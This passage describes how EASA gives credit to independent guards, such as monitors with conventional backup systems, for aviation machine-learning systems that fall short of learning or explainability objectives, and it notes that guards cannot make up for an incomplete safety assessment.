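EASA gives more explicit credit to guards. If an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning or explainability, a guard, such as a monitor with a conventional backup system, may reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. EASA may require the guard to be independent of the network, and the guard cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment.
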